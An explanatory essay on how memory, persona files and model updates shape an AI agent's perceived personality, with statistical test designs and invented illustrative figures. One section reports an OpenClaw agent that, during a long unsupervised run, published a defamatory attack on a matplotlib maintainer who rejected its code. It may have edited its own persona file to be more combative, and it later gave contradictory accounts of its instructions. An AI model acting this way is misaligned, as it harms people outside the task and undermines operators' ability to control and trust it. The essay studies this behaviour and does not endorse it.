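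If the transcripts gave no clue, each user would have a 50% chance of being right. Suppose that 62 of the 100 choose correctly. The probability of at least 62 correct guesses by luck is

P(X ≥ 62) = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0105, summed over k from 62 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k users out of 100. A result this good would therefore occur by chance about 1% of the time. This is a one-sided probability, which is appropriate if the investigator decided in advance to look only for success above 50%.

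The result would be good evidence of some recognisable difference, but a modest one. If a share r of users truly recognise their agent and the rest guess, the expected success rate is r + (1 − r)/2. A success rate of 62% gives r = 0.24, so only about a quarter of users would have recognised their own Robin. The 95% interval for the success rate is roughly 52% to 71%, which corresponds to 4% to 42% of users recognising their agent.

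A failure would be less informative. At least 59 of the 100 users have to be right to reach the usual 5% threshold, and if the true success rate were 62%, a trial of this size would reach it only about three times in four. An investigator who wants to rule out weak recognition needs several hundred users.

Users could also succeed for reasons other than personality. The editor may have missed a clue, such as an example about sailing in answers to a user who sails. To check, the investigator could give the same pairs to strangers, along with a list of facts about the user. If the strangers do better than 50%, some of those facts have leaked into the answers.

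Another possibility is that users choose the transcript that sounds like themselves, because the agent has picked up their vocabulary. To test this, strangers could read a sample of each user's own messages and then try to match transcripts to users. If they do this as well as the users do, the agent may have acquired a recognisable manner, but it is copied from the user.

A variant of the test would compare memory with the persona directly. Suppose half the users had a Robin with a playful persona prompt and the other half had a Robin with a reserved one. The investigator pairs each user with someone from the other half and swaps their agents' memories. Each user then chooses between the familiar persona with a stranger's memory and an unfamiliar persona with their own agent's memory. If 80 of 100 users chose the familiar persona, most of them would be recognising Robin by its persona prompt,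 a few lines that a designer wrote before the users first spoke to it.

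## Follow agents and users over weeks, edits and model updates

If a user picks out her own Robin in a blind test, that shows only that she could recognise it that day. Months later, Robin's notes will be longer, Robin may have rewritten its own persona file, and a newer model may be producing its answers. Any of these changes can alter how Robin comes across, but they involve memory in different ways, so investigators need to test each one separately.

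| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Expected result if memory carries the personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | The notes, as they accumulate | Model, persona file, harness | Agents keep their differences, or drift as their notes do |
| Model change | The model | Notes, persona file, harness | Users still recognise their agent |
| Memory loss | The notes, which disappear | Model, persona file, harness | Users feel they are talking to somebody else |

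The results are more informative together. If users still recognise Robin under a new model but not without its notes, the personality they perceive comes from memory. If they recognise Robin without its notes but not under a new model, the personality comes mainly from the model. If they recognise Robin in both cases, they are probably responding to the persona file, or perhaps only to the name.

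### Twelve weeks with the same model

To track how an agent changes as it ages, an investigator can save Robin's files every week and later ask every saved version Cara's questions on the same day. Otherwise, any changes the provider makes to the model or harness during the twelve weeks could also affect the answers. As before, a shift counts only if it exceeds the noise floor.

Suppose Ana's copy scores 4.0 for playfulness in week 1 and Ben's scores 2.0, and in week 12 they score 3.4 and 1.4. Both have become less playful, but they are still 2 points apart. Psychologists call the shared drop a mean-level change, and they call the preserved order rank-order stability. The steady gap supports the idea that memory makes agents individuals. But Ana never meets Ben's copy, so she sees only that Robin has become less fun.

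With many agents, the investigator can correlate the scores from the two weeks. Noise lowers this correlation even if no agent has changed. The usual correction is

r_true = r_observed / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the scores in each week, for example their ICCs. If both reliabilities are 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.6 implies a true one of 0.75.

### Summaries of summaries

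As notes accumulate, the harness condenses them, and weeks later it may condense the result again. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term semantic drift for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. An error in a fixed database affects only the answers that retrieve it, but an agent that keeps rewriting its memory also uses the error when it writes the next version. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for personal agents, adds that such errors occur without warning and that nobody can correct them once the original history is gone.

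Here is how one of Ana's notes might change:

- Week 1: Ana was worried about her rent, and a joke about her shelf cheered her up.
- Week 4: Jokes cheer Ana up when she is worried.
- Week 8: Ana likes jokes about her worries.
- Week 12: Always joke about Ana's worries.

Each version is a fairly plausible summary of the one before, but the last is terrible advice. Following it would also make Robin more consistent, because Ana would meet the same flippancy every time she was upset. She could reasonably take it for Robin's character.

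Other details are lost. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability q, the detail survives n rewrites with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.95, about 54% of details survive twelve weekly rewrites, but only about 1% survive 90 nightly ones. In practice, q varies between details, and a summariser will probably keep an allergy longer than a pun. That is sensible for an assistant, although the puns may matter more to Robin's personality.

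Summarising might also erase the differences between agents, because the same model usually writes the summaries for every user. Suppose each rewrite moves the notes 5% of the way towards that model's own style. The gap in style between Ana's notes and Ben's shrinks by the same factor, 0.95ⁿ, unless new conversations renew it. After 90 nights, each agent's notes would be very stable but would sound like every other agent's.

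How fast this happens in a real agent is unknown. Even one round can matter, since a single summary stopped the small model tested by Choi and colleagues from picking up the large one's search habit. To measure the effect of repetition, an investigator could keep the original conversations and build two memories from them, one through nightly rewrites and the other by summarising the whole history once. If Robin's behaviour differs more between these two memories than between two independent single summaries, the repeated rewriting is responsible.

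Deliberate forgetting also affects which notes last. Lam and colleagues describe a rule that gives each note the weight

w(Δ) = exp(−(Δ/η)^κ)

where Δ is the time since the harness last retrieved the note, η sets the speed of forgetting and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, a note that has gone 60 days without use has a weight of 0.14, and the harness might archive it. A note that comes up every week never falls below 0.79. Ana's running joke would last, while something she confided once would fade, even if it mattered more to her. The rule therefore tends to preserve whatever manner the agent already shows most often.

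A note can also lose influence even if its wording stays the same. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that models make less use of information in the middle of a long prompt. A line about Ana's sense of humour may therefore have more effect in a short file than in the same file a year later, when it has grown longer.

### When the agent can edit its persona

One way to protect an agent's identity from such drift is to keep the persona out of the memory. Zhu and colleagues do this by storing it in a separate SOUL.md file. But an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own SOUL.md, and each edit then influences every later session, including those in which it edits the file again.

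Suppose Ana thanks Robin for a blunt answer, and Robin adds "be blunt" to its persona file. It then gives more blunt answers, some of which are well received, and a month later it changes the line to "never soften criticism". Experience has changed Robin's personality, as the claim about memory predicts. But the change is now stored in the persona file, so it would remain even if every note were deleted. An investigator who tested only the final Robin would attribute its personality to the persona file and miss that experience had led Robin to edit that file.

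Freezing the file in half of the copies would show how much of the drift depends on self-editing. With a dated record of edits, an investigator can also check whether a change in an agent's manner came before or after a particular edit. Shapira and colleagues, for example, logged every write to their OpenClaw agents' text files and linked it to the session in which it happened.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

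The best-known case of a possibly self-edited persona has no public log of this kind. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh describes the incident over several posts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had submitted code for a minor speed improvement, a task Shambaugh had prepared for newcomers. He closed the submission because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

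Shambaugh considered two explanations. Somebody might have told the agent to retaliate, either in a message or in its persona file, SOUL.md, or the behaviour might have emerged from that file, perhaps after the agent had edited it. OpenClaw's default file encourages an agent to have opinions and to be resourceful. He suggested that an agent that also had the role of a scientific coding specialist might have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity, but said that he did not know the cause.

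Shambaugh found from activity records that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that nobody was directing each step by hand, but it doesn't rule out an instruction given before the session began. Shambaugh asked the unknown operator for the history of SOUL.md.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, as reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He called the project a "social experiment" and said that he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, a denial that Shambaugh believed. He usually sent the agent short messages, such as "Respond how you want." He also published its SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong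 opinions and not to stand down.

But the published file is only one version. The operator had been switching the agent among models from several providers, and he could not say which model had introduced or changed some of the combative lines. He assumed the file had drifted after he connected the agent to Moltbook. That leaves at least five possible causes, which may have acted together.

| Possible cause | Evidence | What could settle it |
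|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered the attack | He denies it | His complete messages to the agent |
| The operator wrote a combative persona | The published file is combative | Dated versions of SOUL.md |
| The agent made its persona more combative | The file invited edits, and the operator suspects drift | Dated versions of SOUL.md and the sessions behind each edit |
| Notes about earlier disputes provoked it | Unknown | A copy of the memory from just before the post |
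| The model in use was prone to such attacks | The operator used several models | Repeated tests of each model with the same files |

The agent's account is little help. In a later comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

The case shows that an agent can publish a personal attack during a long unsupervised run, even if its persona file doesn't explicitly tell it to. It doesn't show that the agent became hostile by editing its own file, and one outburst isn't enough to establish a trait. An investigator could present the same rejection to many fresh copies, some with OpenClaw's default file and others with the published one, and count each model's hostile replies with each file. A large difference would suggest that the published file contributed to the hostility, but it wouldn't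 show who wrote the lines responsible.

### Old notes, new model

Updates to commercial chatbots provide rough natural experiments on the second kind of stability. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two such updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering.

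The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified the tone and main emotion of each post and looked for expressions of loss.

| Product | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Some users said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

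These percentages describe posts rather than people, and an update can change who posts. The negative share could therefore rise without any contented user changing their mind. If 13 of 100 Replika posts were negative before the update, 40 additional complaints would raise the negative share to 38%. For ChatGPT, about 19 additional complaints per 100 posts would produce the reported rise. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users are self-selected and probably include many heavy users. Still, the complaints show that at least some people perceived a change of identity, and their wording expresses more than annoyance at a lost feature.

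If memory carries an agent's personality, that personality should change when an update deletes the agent's notes or stops retrieving them. A perceived change in personality after an update counts against this claim only if the new model receives the same notes as the old one.

For Replika, the evidence doesn't settle this. Users' posts can't show what the app stored or what reached the prompt after the update. The update also restricted behaviour, which a company can do through a filter or new instructions without changing the model or the memory. A partner who suddenly refuses all intimacy may seem like a different person even if they remember the relationship perfectly.

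ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 is a better case because users' stored memories probably survived it, at least for those who had memory turned on, judging by OpenAI's own history of the memory feature. None of the major changes in that history coincides with GPT-5's arrival. But nobody has matched the complaints to the prompts behind them, and OpenAI could also have changed the system prompt or the way the harness selects memories. Such changes can matter a great deal. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by the software company LangChain in which a better harness raised the same model's success on programming tasks from 52.8% to 66.5%.

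If the memories did survive, they weren't enough to preserve the character these users had known in GPT-4o. This isn't very surprising, since the entries that Dash and colleagues examined described the user, not ChatGPT's manner. The complaints are thus moderate evidence that notes about a user don't preserve an agent's personality when the model changes. They provide little evidence about agents like OpenClaw's, whose files may also record how the agent talks.

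Users' expectations are another problem. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, so people knew when to look for a difference. Some might have perceived one even if the model had stayed the same.

Some users also carry a character from one product to another themselves. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed a role-player who had been attached to one invented character for six or seven years. The role-player now used the companion app Xingye and had previously used Character.AI, ChatGPT and Kimi. No single product's memory could have supplied all of that continuity, so much of it must have come from the user, who knew the character and could restore it.

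### Lapses, and memories at the wrong moment

Users can find memory important to a companion's character when it works. Guo and colleagues held two rounds of interviews with 14 users, eight of whom talked specifically about memory. One said that a companion that remembers unprompted "feels like he is a real person". Another felt the character had lived through their stories with them. Both users linked memory to the impression of a continuing individual, but the interviewees had chosen these products and had no forgetful version for comparison.

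When a chatbot seems to forget something, the user can't easily tell whether the harness never stored it, failed to retrieve it, or supplied it to a model that ignored it. One interviewee had to resend instructions and materials for an image, though the chatbot had already received them. Guo and colleagues point out that this happened during a task and may not have involved memory between sessions.

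Accurate memories caused trouble too. A user who was happily singing karaoke was asked "are you okay?" because of a low mood two days earlier. In a role-play, a character broke off a life-or-death conflict to soothe a recorded fear of thunder. A user who wanted an iced drink on a hot day was reminded to avoid cold things because of an old preference, and complained, "He does not respect my current choice."

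The user who made that complaint saw the companion as disrespectful, though the cause was probably an outdated note or poor use of it. The interruption over thunder likewise made the character less consistent with the scene it was playing. Memory mistakes can therefore shape an agent's perceived personality, and more memory can make a character less stable.

Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) tracked impressions of memory from day to day in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*. They had 24 university students talk to InteLLA, a voice agent running on GPT-4o-mini, for about five minutes on each of ten days. The harness summarised every session, retrieved relevant parts of past conversations and began each new session by referring to the previous one. After each session, the students rated whether InteLLA remembered past conversations and understood them, along with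 familiarity, willingness to disclose, conversational quality and enjoyment.

All the students used the same memory system throughout, but their ratings of its memory still rose and fell. Students' earlier familiarity, enjoyment and willingness to disclose predicted how highly they rated InteLLA's memory in the next session. Higher memory ratings predicted more willingness to disclose in the following session, which was associated with more enjoyment. The quality of a conversation mattered most for enjoyment that day and did not carry over to the next session. The researchers did not vary the memory system, so these are correlations, but they fit the Oxford trial's finding that people can mistake a warm manner for memory.

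Sumida and colleagues also counted "crashes" in each rating, which they defined as changes more than one standard deviation below the average change. Perceived memory crashed in 24 of 202 transitions between sessions, or 11.9%, and surged in 29. Because the threshold depends on the spread of the data, about 16% of changes would count as crashes however well the memory worked, if the changes followed a bell curve. The 11.9% is therefore not a failure rate. To measure the effect of a real lapse, the researchers would have to block retrieval in randomly chosen sessions.

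Research on people suggests that memory loss may affect perceived identity less than a change of character does. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement, whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character, such as a loss of empathy or honesty, were the main predictor of a perceived change of identity, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. If people judge agents in the same way, a model that became colder would seem less like itself than one that became forgetful, which fits the reaction to GPT-5. The comparison is limited because a patient keeps a face, a voice and a place in the family, and relatives have known the person for decades, while an agent that loses its notes may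 keep only its name and the manner it learned in training. That manner may also depend partly on the notes, so deleting them could change the agent's character as well as its recall.

### Familiarity can look like personality

Users change over these weeks too. Suppose Robin has no memory and its playfulness varies from one conversation to the next with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If Ana's impression is the average playfulness over her n conversations so far, its standard error is 0.8/√n, which is 0.4 points after four conversations and 0.1 after 64. Her impression becomes steadier although Robin hasn't changed, and she may well say that Robin has settled into a personality.

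Familiarity can also make an agent seem deeper. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions about privacy, and many had disclosed more to their companions over time. When a user says more about a problem, even an agent without persistent memory has more to respond to in that conversation. In DeepMind's trial, users also came to feel closer to every chatbot, including the one without memory.

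Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *How AI Companionship Develops*. They surveyed 303 users of AI companions about the companion each already had. They then had 110 of these users talk to Study Bot, a new and deliberately generic chatbot, once a week for four weeks and rate it after every session.

At first, participants saw Study Bot quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge. How they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot, which suggests they brought much of their impression of Study Bot with them.

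These users had only three sessions with Study Bot, and many had presumably used their own companions for much longer. If three weeks are enough to close much of the gap, a long stored history can't explain everything users perceive in an established companion's character.

But the result doesn't show that memory is irrelevant. Everyone used the same Study Bot, so nobody compared versions with and without memory. The 110 people were about 76% of those who started, and people who disliked the bot may have been more likely to leave. Someone who tends to give high ratings will give them to both agents. The measures covered things such as how much agency the agent seemed to have, how engaged the user was and how strong the bond felt. Two agents can score the same on all of these and still have opposite personalities, just as a person can feel equally close to a sarcastic friend and a gentle one.

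Familiarity is therefore a strong rival explanation for why users feel that an agent is a steady, known individual, but it explains less well why they perceive different personalities. If Ana calls her copy of the agent playful, Ben calls his terse, and strangers who read the transcripts agree with both of them, familiarity can't have produced the difference.

### A hypothetical trial with an announced update

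A single trial could combine the loss of notes with a change of model and also measure familiarity. Suppose 480 people have each used a copy of Robin for three months. The investigator randomly divides them into four groups of 120 and tells them all that Robin has been updated, although in one group nothing has changed. Because everyone gets the same announcement, the expectation of a change can't explain differences between the groups. The investigator tells the participants the truth afterwards.

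They then rate, from 0 to 100, how much Robin still seems like the same individual. These results are invented.

| What changed | Rating after 1 week | Rating after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 | 88 |
| Neutral text replaced the notes | 66 | 84 |
| A new model replaced the old one | 58 | 72 |
| Both | 41 | 65 |

After a week, losing the notes lowers the score by 18 points under the old model and 17 under the new one. Changing the model lowers it more, by 26 points with the notes and 25 without them. The unchanged Robin scores only 84, so the announcement alone may have led some people to see a difference.

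If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance can produce differences of about 6 points between two groups of this size. So after four weeks, losing the notes under the old model no longer has a clear effect (84 vs. 88), but changing the model still does (72 vs. 88).

The recovery from 66 to 84 may have occurred because users became familiar with the altered Robin, or because Robin wrote new notes during the month. The investigator can separate these causes by preventing half of the copies that lost their notes from storing anything new. If those copies recover just as well, users have got used to a Robin that remembers nothing about them.
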